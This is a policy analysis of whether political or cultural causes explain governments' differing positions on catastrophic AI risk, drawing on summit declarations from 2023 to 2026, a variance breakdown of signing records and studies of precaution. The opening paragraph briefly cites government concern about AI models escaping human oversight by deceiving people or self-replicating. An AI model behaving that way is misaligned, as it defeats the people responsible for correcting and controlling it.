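# Political and cultural sources of disagreement over catastrophic AI risk

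## Two explanations of why governments disagree

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments that discuss it mostly have two dangers in mind. One is misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The other is loss of human control, when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described both dangers in a joint statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They listed models that could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

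Governments disagree about how much weight to give this risk and whether to act against it together. Some have also changed their own positions recently. In November 2023 the United States, 27 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Fifteen months later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" stifles competition and shuts developing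 countries out of the AI economy.

In September 2026, the same administration agreed with China to open a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That month President Trump also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his stance even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

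One explanation of why governments disagree is political. American AI policy reversed twice in three years without matching changes in the country's moral and religious traditions. The government in office did change, and each administration faced pressure from competition with China and from the interests of a fast-growing industry. The rival, cultural explanation is that governments differ because their societies have different moral traditions and different outlooks on risk, authority and technology. This explanation is appealing because anyone who compares Washington, Brussels and Beijing at a single moment finds different philosophies alongside different AI policies.

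Most of the evidence comes from a series of intergovernmental AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, participants focused on the safety of the most advanced models. In Seoul, in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration that backed government institutes for AI safety. In Paris, in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the focus to investment and the use of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. In New Delhi, in February 2026, the Indian hosts put access and development first. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall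 for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

### Four kinds of support

"Supporting cooperation" can mean at least four things, and a government can do any of them without the others.

1. It can acknowledge the risk. Xi did so at the Washington summit of September 2026, when he said that AI development should always stay under human control. Acknowledgement costs little, though it can matter a good deal to what officials may later propose.
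2. It can sign a text. How much a signature means depends on what the text asks for. The Bletchley signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier models (models at or near the most capable level of their time), and they noted that national approaches may differ. Nobody had to stop doing anything.
3. It can build institutions. Around the Bletchley summit the British government set up what it described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and does research on them.
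4. It can accept limits on its own developers, meaning rules that a company must obey even when they delay or prevent the release of a profitable model.

In 2026 the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes as noteworthy after the country's refusal to sign the declaration in Paris. Yet Kratsios used the same summit to "totally reject global governance of AI". The two acts were compatible because the New Delhi text consists largely of initiatives labelled voluntary or non-binding.

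Washington also has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, inside the Commerce Department. Its staff have recently been reporting informally to the White House, which has raised doubts about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. This government would seem cooperative if judged only by what it has signed, but not if judged only by binding limits.

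A country's *national position* is everything its government says, signs and builds, and the constraints it accepts. Different parts of that position may have different explanations. A new president can change the tone of a speech in a day, but a testing institute has staff, budgets and contracts with companies, and tends to remain after the tone has changed.

### Fast causes and slow causes

A *political source* of a national position can change within a few years, when a new party takes office, a rival state catches up, or an industry becomes so valuable that ministers hesitate to burden it. A *cultural source* changes over generations, so it should outlast many elections and party congresses. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* gives a cultural example from Sarah Bosscha, a researcher who compares European and Chinese AI legislation. She said that European rules have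 no counterpart to the Confucian value of harmony, which people often read as each person's duty to help the community flourish. If such a value shapes policy, a Chinese official might find it natural to restrain a company for the sake of social order, where an American official would first ask whose liberty the rule restricts.

Subject matter does not determine whether a disagreement's source is political or cultural. For example, if a party campaigns on religious themes and the national position changes when that party wins or loses, the change has a political cause.

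The hard case is *political culture*, a nation's lasting habits of thought about the state, liberty and foreign authority. Kratsios drew on it heavily in his New Delhi speech. He warned that people will use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control", called on countries not to sacrifice "national self-determination", and closed with the American Founders. One can read this equally well as the line of one administration or as a very old American suspicion of distant rulers that this administration happened to voice. I think most historians of the United States would grant that both readings contain some truth, but the two readings predict different things.

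The old American suspicion of international commitments does not by itself determine a government's position on AI, since the American government that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not keep its distance from such commitments. The suspicion may still make some positions easier to defend at home than others.

### The case that values matter less than people suppose

Scholars from Cambridge and Beijing questioned the cultural explanation three years before Bletchley, in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). They drew on a July 2019 workshop with researchers from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, and asked what keeps Europe and North America from working with East Asia on AI ethics and governance.

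Their explanation begins with mistrust, above all between the United States and China, which they trace to two sources. The political source is a history of tension between the two powers, which feeds a *race narrative*, an account of AI development as a contest that one side will win. The philosophical source is a difference in traditions, which leads people to perceive an unresolvable conflict of values. They hold that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to real and fundamental disagreement, undermines trust.

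They support this with examples. In November 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed its data privacy standards, though Western observers often assume China is lax about privacy. Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and overlook how much American and European privacy rules differ. Several scholars describe China's social credit system as a collection of separate schemes, many of whose measures target fraud and local corruption, whereas Western media presented it as a single score for 1.4 billion citizens.

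The most telling case is the translation of China's 2017 plan for AI, which set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions translated this as "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would dominate the industry by 2030.

These cases show that each side misreads the other, but not how much of the mistrust comes from misreading. The translation case is also weaker than it looks. Better translation would remove an exaggeration but not the rivalry, because an American strategist could still worry about a China that becomes only one of the leading centres.

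The second part of the argument, which does not depend on how large the value differences are, is that people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the principles behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which judges and citizens settle a particular case without settling the theory that would justify the decision. The philosopher John Rawls's related idea of an overlapping consensus describes groups that support the same norm, each for its own reasons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's example that Buddhism and most Western philosophies can ground the same human rights, even though they disagree about the place of the human agent in the cosmos. By the same logic, a government that values each individual life and one that values social harmony could both require tests for whether a model helps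 people make pathogens.

Critics of this approach fear that it yields norms too vague to mean anything, or agreements that break easily because the parties share no underlying conviction. Proponents reply that a norm supported by several traditions is more durable than one that rests on a single tradition. This is a good answer when the threat to an agreement is philosophical disagreement, but such support offers less protection when a country's government changes and its philosophy does not.

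They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can reach agreement without consensus on fundamental ethics. Countries from many traditions joined it, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has. They also cite a similar split over a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2018, its opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France, while China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. These positions are hard to explain by a difference between Eastern and Western ethics.

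The authors also suggest that, because every culture cares about safety and security, agreements to avoid threats to these "may be an easier starting point" than agreement on a positive vision of the future. Their summary for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gives safety standards as an example of an area that needs global consensus. The Bletchley declaration fits the suggestion well, since China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and the United States all signed the same warning. But signing required little of these governments, and the authors did not test the idea, which they offered in passing as a subject for joint research.

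### What the authors concede

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect "deep and fundamental disagreements" to remain about the relation between the individual, society and the state, about how closely the civil, private and military sectors should work together, and about matters of social policy. Countries may also disagree about how much weight to give a principle they share, such as privacy, when it conflicts with another, such as security.

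A later concession in the paper matters more for catastrophic risk. If developers build systems more capable than humans, someone must decide which values those systems should follow, and the paper accepts that this would make global agreement on values much more important and urgent. Agreeing on rules while leaving principles aside works for a ban on helping terrorists, but it works less well for deciding what goals a very powerful system should have.

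They also largely leave politics to later research, though they write that power relations and political tensions are probably significant barriers beyond values and misunderstandings. They give misunderstanding more weight relative to value conflict than the usual view does, but they do not say how political tension compares with either. In a later interview with Gabbott, ÓhÉigeartaigh went further and pointed to industrial interest. "If there is a race," he said, "it's between U.S. tech companies", and he worried that talk of staying ahead of China serves to justify moving faster than would be ideal.

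### The political thesis

The political thesis, which addresses the comparison that the 2020 paper left open, is that *political sources explain more of the variation in national positions on catastrophic AI risk since 2023 than cultural sources do*. The variation includes differences between countries and *within-country variation*, the changes in one country's position over time.

This thesis is about why governments differ, and it still allows culture to matter in other ways. A horror of mass death may be why governments discuss catastrophic risk at all, but because all societies share it, it cannot explain their differences. Culture may also determine which arguments a minister uses, or how far a government can go before its voters object. A single country whose policy plainly follows a religious teaching would not refute the thesis, which compares how much political and cultural causes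 matter across the whole record.

The thesis is easiest to defend for reversals such as the American one, because culture changes too slowly to cause a sudden shift by itself. Differences between countries are harder to attribute to either politics or culture, and a critic could argue that parties and rivalries themselves have cultural roots. China and the United States differ in their philosophical traditions, but also in their form of government, their position in the AI competition and the companies they have to protect. Comparing the two countries is not enough to show which of these differences explains their disagreement.

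## How to tell a political cause from a cultural one

A cause that stays the same cannot by itself explain an effect that changes. The United States reversed its position between Bletchley and Paris, but its moral traditions did not change in that time, so the explanation must include something that did. Economists similarly decline to explain a financial crash by greed, since bankers were presumably just as greedy during the boom.

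This inference rules out only the purest cultural explanation, that traditions alone determine what a government does. Culture can still matter in two ways that allow sudden change.

Culture may set the level around which positions move. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how far a government will restrict its own AI developers, one country might move between 2 and 5 as its parties alternate in office, and another between 6 and 9. Party politics would explain all the movement within each country, but not why the first country's strictest government is more permissive than the second's laxest. A lasting outlook on the state might explain that difference.

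Culture may also determine how a country reacts to events. Suppose that an AI system breaks into hospital networks in two countries in the same week. In one, the public expects the state to license dangerous things, and parliament passes a testing law, while in the other, people expect courts to sort out the damage, and the hospitals sue. The break-in prompted both responses, but they differed because of each country's long-standing habits.

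Both possibilities fit in one line:

position = level + sensitivity × circumstances

A country's position on catastrophic AI risk depends on its baseline position, its political circumstances, such as which party is in office, and its sensitivity to changes in those circumstances. The baseline and the sensitivity may be cultural. If circumstances stay the same, so does the position, however strong the culture. If they change, the position moves by the size of the change multiplied by the country's sensitivity to it. A reversal therefore shows that some fast-changing cause was at work, but culture may still have affected how far the position moved.

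Slow cultural trends can have sudden effects. A society might lose trust in experts over thirty years, for example, with no effect on policy until that loss of trust decides a close election. But a trend that runs in one direction crosses a threshold only once, so it can't explain why the United States signed in 2023 and 2024, refused in early 2025, and signed again in early 2026.

A difference between countries that lasted from Bletchley to late 2026 is not necessarily cultural, because political causes can also stay constant for three years. The United States and China were rivals throughout that period, and France had the same president.

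### The signing record

One can put a rough number on how much positions change over time and how much they differ between countries. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. When every country has the same number of observations, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between country averages + average variance within countries

All the variance would lie between countries if they differed from one another but each always did the same thing, and all of it would lie within countries if their averages were identical but each changed what it did over time.

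The table applies this to three governments and five international texts on AI. A 1 means the government signed or endorsed the text, and a 0 means its name is missing.

| Text | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
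| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

China, France and the United States are all listed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with a list of 27 countries that does not include China. At the Paris summit, China and France, the host, signed the declaration, and the United States refused. All three endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The longest version of its list of endorsers has 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) launched with the support of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European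 Commission, but none of the three countries was on the launch list.

The variance of a set of ones and zeros is the share of ones multiplied by the share of zeros. The table has 10 ones in 15 cells, so its total variance is 0.667 × 0.333, or 0.222. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, within both the United States and China, and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, within France. The average across the three countries is 0.213. The variance between the country averages of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 is only 0.009. Differences within countries therefore account for 96 percent of the total variance.

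If this is accurate, lasting differences between the three countries could explain the remaining 4 percent of the variation, but that figure is much less certain than it looks.

### Why the 96 percent is weak evidence

The result depends heavily on one cell, France's absence from the September call. The call remained open for endorsement after its launch on 21 September. If France joined, its record would become five ones, the total variance would fall to 0.196, and the part within countries would fall to 0.160, or 82 percent of the total. France's absence is also hard to interpret. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that not signing a text is different from opposing it, and that the French minister for AI had not commented.

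Seven weeks later, the French presidency issued its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries signed it, including France and Canada but not the United States or China, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A government that had turned against AI safety in September would hardly have issued this text in November. Adding the Paris Call to the table as a sixth row would bring the share within countries to 90 percent.

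China's zero for Seoul has a similar problem. Besides the ministerial statement, the summit produced leaders' texts that were not open to all countries. For example, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) came from the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. China may be absent only because it was not part of that group. The ministerial statement had a wider membership, so it is the better test, but a missing name there is not a recorded refusal either. Without Seoul, the share within countries is 94 percent, or 78 percent if one also counts France as a supporter of the September call.

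The split of variance within and between countries depends heavily on which countries are compared, and these three were picked by hand, not sampled from the world's governments. Replacing France with Germany, which signed all five texts, again puts 82 percent of the variance within countries. But comparing Germany with a state that signed none would put all of the variance between countries, and comparing it with Canada and Australia, which also signed all five, would leave no variance to divide.

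The worst flaw is that signatories of the five texts endorsed different things. At Seoul, ministers said they would work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and recognised governments' growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of such models. The New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety", and its passage on security commends voluntary measures led by industry. Signatories of the September call asked for mandatory testing before release. A government could therefore sign some of the texts and refuse others without changing its view.

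All three governments signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and none signed the September call. Such shared responses account for 60 percent of the total variance (0.133) and probably reflect the texts more than the signatories. Another 36 percent (0.080) comes from one government acting differently from the other two. That is still nine times the variance between country averages, but it rests on very few decisions, mainly China's absence at Seoul and the American refusal to sign in Paris.

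Even this remainder may not be political. A government with a permanent dislike of outside constraint would sign texts that require little and refuse those that require more, so its record would vary even if its outlook never changed. The American record fits this description in 2026, when the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration and stayed out of the September call. The description fits poorly with Seoul, where in May 2024 the United States accepted a text far more specific about catastrophic risk than the Paris statement it refused nine months later. The comparison is imperfect, because the Paris statement also covered other matters and Washington had its own reasons for refusing it. But it is better evidence of a real change of position than the 96 percent, because it compares the same country's responses to texts on subjects as similar as the record allows.

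Comparing similar countries can also help separate political causes from cultural ones. Britain and the United States have the same record on the five texts, while Canada and Australia, which share much of their inheritance, including the common law, signed all five. A shared English-speaking outlook, suspicious of regulators and fond of commerce, therefore can't explain the British and American record unless Canada and Australia lack the relevant part of it. Otherwise the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in what the American and British governments hoped to gain from their AI industries.

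### Precaution in Europe and America

The five texts span only three years, but research on older technologies covers a longer period. That research concerns a stereotype that has carried over to AI, that Europeans regulate a danger before anyone has proved it while Americans wait until people have died.

The political scientist David Vogel tested the stereotype in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He compared American and European rules on health, safety and environmental risks over five decades from 1960, covering food, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products. He found that American rules were usually stricter until about 1990. American cars had catalytic converters from the mid-1970s, while the European Community did not in effect require them until the early 1990s. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in 1978, well before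 most of Europe did. After 1990 the roles reversed, and the European Union adopted stricter rules on genetically modified food, hazardous substances in electronics and, in 2006, industrial chemicals in general.

Vogel attributes the reversal to changes in public pressure, in the preferences of influential officials and in the standard of evidence regulators had to meet. A series of food scares in Europe, especially over mad cow disease in 1996, damaged trust in existing regulators. In the United States, the two parties had once competed to look green, but they fought over regulation after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. If Europeans were cautious by temperament and Americans bold, the reversal should not have happened.

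A cultural theorist could fairly reply that three decades is about a generation, long enough for outlooks to shift, and that public pressure is not purely political, because culture may strongly influence what a population finds alarming. But the change in Congress took one election, and American attitudes to nature are unlikely to have changed that fast.

Vogel chose well-known controversies, which may not be typical. To address this problem, *The Reality of Precaution* (Wiener, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) supplements its case studies with a random sample of 100 risks from a list of almost 3,000 drawn from earlier literature. The researchers judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average across all the risks and years. They did find a modest shift toward greater European strictness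 after about 1990, in the direction Vogel describes but much weaker. For the largest group of risks, the relative position of the two sides never changed.

The case studies make it hard to believe that Europeans or Americans have a general attitude to risk. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef and genetically modified crops, while the United States was stricter about fine particles from diesel engines and the chance of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood. Someone who assumed that Americans were bolder would have predicted about half of these differences correctly.

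The two books disagree about the size of the shift, mainly because they count different risks. In a random sample, an obscure solvent counts as much as climate change, so the average is a poor guide to the few risks that voters and ministers care about. Advanced AI is now one of those few, so Vogel's prominent cases may be the closer precedent. The sampled risks with a stable ranking still give the cultural explanation some support. In some of them one side was consistently stricter, which a lasting cultural outlook could explain, though so could the lasting presence of an industry. Neither book covers China or a technology that two rival powers regard as decisive for their security.

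Both studies are evidence against the argument, common in discussions of AI, that a country's position on a particular risk follows from its supposed attitude to risk in general. For example, the president of the European Commission signed the September call at launch and the president of France did not, though both answer to publics stereotyped as cautious.

### What each explanation predicts

A cultural explanation is hard to disprove if its defenders choose the relevant tradition after seeing what the government did. Someone could cite the Confucian value of harmony to explain why China signed at Bletchley, then cite Chinese attachment to sovereignty to explain its absence at Seoul. Political explanations have the same problem, because there is always some interest to cite. Stating in advance what each explanation predicts makes both kinds easier to test.

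| Situation | If political sources matter more | If cultural sources matter more |
|---|---|---|
| A new party takes office | The position moves within a year or two, toward what the party's supporters want | The position survives, perhaps in new words |
| The same government meets a stronger rival, a serious incident or a new industrial interest | Leaders revise their position without leaving office | Leaders hold their position, or adapt it along lines their traditions suggest |
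| Two countries share traditions but have different stakes in AI | Their positions differ | Their positions are alike |
| Two countries have different traditions but similar stakes | Their positions are alike | Their positions differ |
| A limit becomes more expensive for domestic companies | Support falls as the cost rises | Support depends on the kind of limit more than on its cost |
| Pollsters ask the public about AI risk | Answers differ more by party than by nation or religion, and shift when party leaders shift | Answers differ more by nation or religion, and hold steady when leaders shift |

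The table leaves out speeches because they can't be used to distinguish a political cause from a cultural one. A minister who is acting on a deep tradition will cite it, but so will one who is acting for a chip company and needs a respectable reason.

So far, the signing record favours the political explanation on two of these predictions. Canada and Australia chose differently from the United States and Britain despite their shared traditions, and the two leading AI powers, with very different traditions, both did not sign the September call. Neither observation is strong evidence, because the call is still open and may gain signatures.

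Political culture lies between the two explanations, so it needs its own prediction. If a lasting American suspicion of foreign authority shapes AI policy, Republican and Democratic administrations should both refuse the same specific thing, such as an international body with power over American companies, while differing on nearly everything else. The five texts cannot test this. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but neither would have given an international body such power, so nobody knows whether the administration would have refused one that did.

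## What the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The American and British refusals in February 2025 look like a break over AI safety, but the document was mostly about other things.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* came out of a two-day summit that France hosted and co-chaired with India. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories affirm six priorities: wider access to AI, especially for developing countries; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

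Few concrete actions followed from these priorities. A group of founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, with help on data, computing and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. None of these commitments was binding, and six days before the summit European Union officials were already processing the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

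The statement barely covers catastrophic risk. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they named was to "information integrity", meaning roughly that false or manipulated content could spread. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They listed safety again among many subjects for "global reflection", along with gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

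The omission dates from at least 30 January, the date of a draft that Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published, so it was not a last-minute concession to Washington. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the draft contained nothing about the security risks of superintelligent systems.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries as signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 signatories. China, India, Indonesia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican all signed, so hardly any large religious or moral tradition lacks a government on the list. China endorsed AI that is "human rights based", which suggests how little can be learned about a government's values from a signature that has no consequences. Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand also signed.

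### The American refusal

Vance addressed the summit on its second day, during his first trip abroad as vice president. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them.

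He mainly criticized the European Union. He attacked its Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the cost to small firms of complying with its data protection law. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Paris declaration mentions neither law and does not contain the word "regulation".

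Vance was more careful about safety than his opening line about AI opportunity suggests. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and he suspected large companies that ask for safety rules of trying to keep out competitors. But near the end he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", and he promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten "all of our people". To prevent such misuse, he proposed working with allies to guard American chips and models rather than reaching an agreement with rivals. The Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away as Vance warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

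Vance asked in Paris for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Kratsios took a harder position a year later in New Delhi, yet the United States endorsed the declaration there, which suggests that the tone of a speech is a poor guide to what a government will sign.

Vance did not mention the declaration, and Washington did not immediately explain its refusal. Journalists and analysts reported objections to particular themes. According to CSIS, the Americans disliked the heavy emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* reports that they also objected to the words "open" and "transparent", even though Vance had promised partners a spirit of openness.

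Most of these objections match the text. Its signatories acknowledged the work of the United Nations, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20, and they recommitted themselves to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The word "inclusive" occurs four times in the body and once in the title. But none of the reported objections concerns catastrophic risk.

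The U.S. government's dislike of words like "inclusive" was also new. The ministerial statement it had signed in Seoul had "Inclusivity" in its title. Americans had been arguing about inclusion for years, and the presidential election of November 2024 put the side that objected to it in charge of foreign policy.

Political culture may still have shaped how Vance made his case. He ended his speech by talking about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. Americans have long made a similar argument about guns. Its appeal to them might explain why Vance expected it to persuade, but not the change since the Seoul summit.

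### The British refusal

Britain's official reason was almost the reverse of the American one. Washington reportedly thought the declaration had too much about multilateral institutions, while London complained that it was unclear about what those institutions would do. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the British government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

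Some evidence supports taking this reason at face value. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior technology minister Clark (2025) said that Britain had worked hard to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security, but could not agree on every part. Britain also signed separate summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce, so it cannot have shared a general American aversion to environmental language. Days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which at least fits a government preoccupied with security.

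The security complaint is still puzzling. A note at the top of Digital Watch's version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had accepted the same limit when it hosted the Bletchley summit, so the missing material was probably not about armies. It may have been about threats such as terrorist misuse and cyberattack, which governments can discuss without touching on military AI. If so, Britain wanted a declaration closer to Bletchley's. In remarks to Reuters that PYMNTS relayed, a British government source did contrast the approach in Paris with that of the 2023 summit, and cited specific language that Britain had been unable to amend.

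Ministers did not identify that language when members of the House of Lords pressed them. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February statement almost word for word when asked a similar question. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

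The rival explanation is that Britain was following the United States. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with Washington and an existing British preference for less precautionary regulation than the European Union's. Alignment is a political source of disagreement. The regulatory preference could be older, though Britain regulated many technologies under European law until it left the Union.

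The timing gives some support to the view that Britain was aligning itself with the United States. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the American objections were already public on Monday, when the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force". On Tuesday both countries declined to sign. Britain also had a reason to avoid a quarrel that week, because President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

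Downing Street denied the connection. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson said, and the prime minister's office claimed not to know the American position or the reasons for it. The second claim is hard to take literally, since the press had already reported American objections and Kyle had spoken about the United States the day before. It could mean only that Washington had given London no formal explanation. The first claim is harder to check. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes one version of the official reason, that the declaration failed to reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" was Vance's theme, though British ministers had their own plans for economic growth.

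The party in office does not explain the British refusal well. The Conservatives had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Labour had since replaced them, but a centre-left party would ordinarily be more comfortable than a conservative one with a text about inclusion, jobs and the environment. If the refusal had a political cause, the likelier ones are Britain's dependence on the United States and its hopes for its AI industry, neither of which changed much with the election. The evidence that Britain was following the United States is circumstantial, but that explanation accounts for the timing, and ministers offered no detailed alternative.

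### What changed in New Delhi

A year later the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American administration and the British Labour government that had refused to sign in Paris were both still in office. The two texts overlap a good deal, so their differences are informative.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on AI safety; a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity | No mention of safety; support for security in AI systems and for voluntary measures led by industry |
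| Global governance | Eight international bodies or groups by name; renewed commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Unnamed "international and other initiatives"; respect for national sovereignty |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Affordable access to AI for all countries and "all sections of society" |
| Environment | AI that is sustainable for people and the planet; an observatory of its energy use | Energy-efficient systems, partly as a way to make AI affordable |
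| Market power | A priority to avoid market concentration | No mention |
| Work | Observatories to study the effect on jobs | Voluntary principles for retraining workers |

The AI Impact Summit declaration in New Delhi removed the names of multilateral bodies and the word "inclusive", and recast environmental protection as efficiency. These changes fit the Americans' reported objections to the Paris text much better than the declaration's weaker language on safety, which cannot be what won them over because those objections did not concern safety.

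The text kept much of the substance of inclusion. Its preamble opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and a later passage describes the world as one family. The endorsers called affordable access to AI critical for every country to develop and use it. The United States could accept that goal once it was stated without the Paris wording or a role for the United Nations.

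The drafters also reassured governments that the New Delhi declaration would commit them to nothing. It uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, while the Paris declaration uses "voluntary" once and never uses "non-binding". Neither text bound anyone, but a government wary of foreign rules would find the New Delhi one easier to defend at home. These labels were in place before the leaders met. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the endorsement, differs from the final version only in small corrections.

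After Paris, Worldcrunch argued that the American objection came from worldview, not language. New Delhi complicates that judgement, because new wording was enough to win an endorsement from an administration whose worldview had not softened. But the new wording included references to national sovereignty and industry-led measures, which suit that worldview, so comparing the two texts cannot fully show whether the administration had disliked certain words or the policies behind them. American circumstances also changed during the year, so the wording may not have been the only reason for the endorsement.

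Differences in wording explain less about Britain's change of position. Britain had complained that the Paris text was unclear about global governance, but the New Delhi text barely mentions the subject. Britain had also wanted more on national security, but the endorsers in New Delhi noted only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. If these were the main reasons Britain refused to sign in Paris, it should have refused again in New Delhi.

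Britain's record is defensible. The New Delhi declaration has a separate section on secure and trusted AI, and a government may find a text that avoids global governance less troubling than one that cites eight bodies without saying what each should do. Still, Britain ended up on the American side both times, as we would expect if it were aligning itself with the United States, although two decisions are not much of a test.

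### Refusing a text that safety advocates disliked

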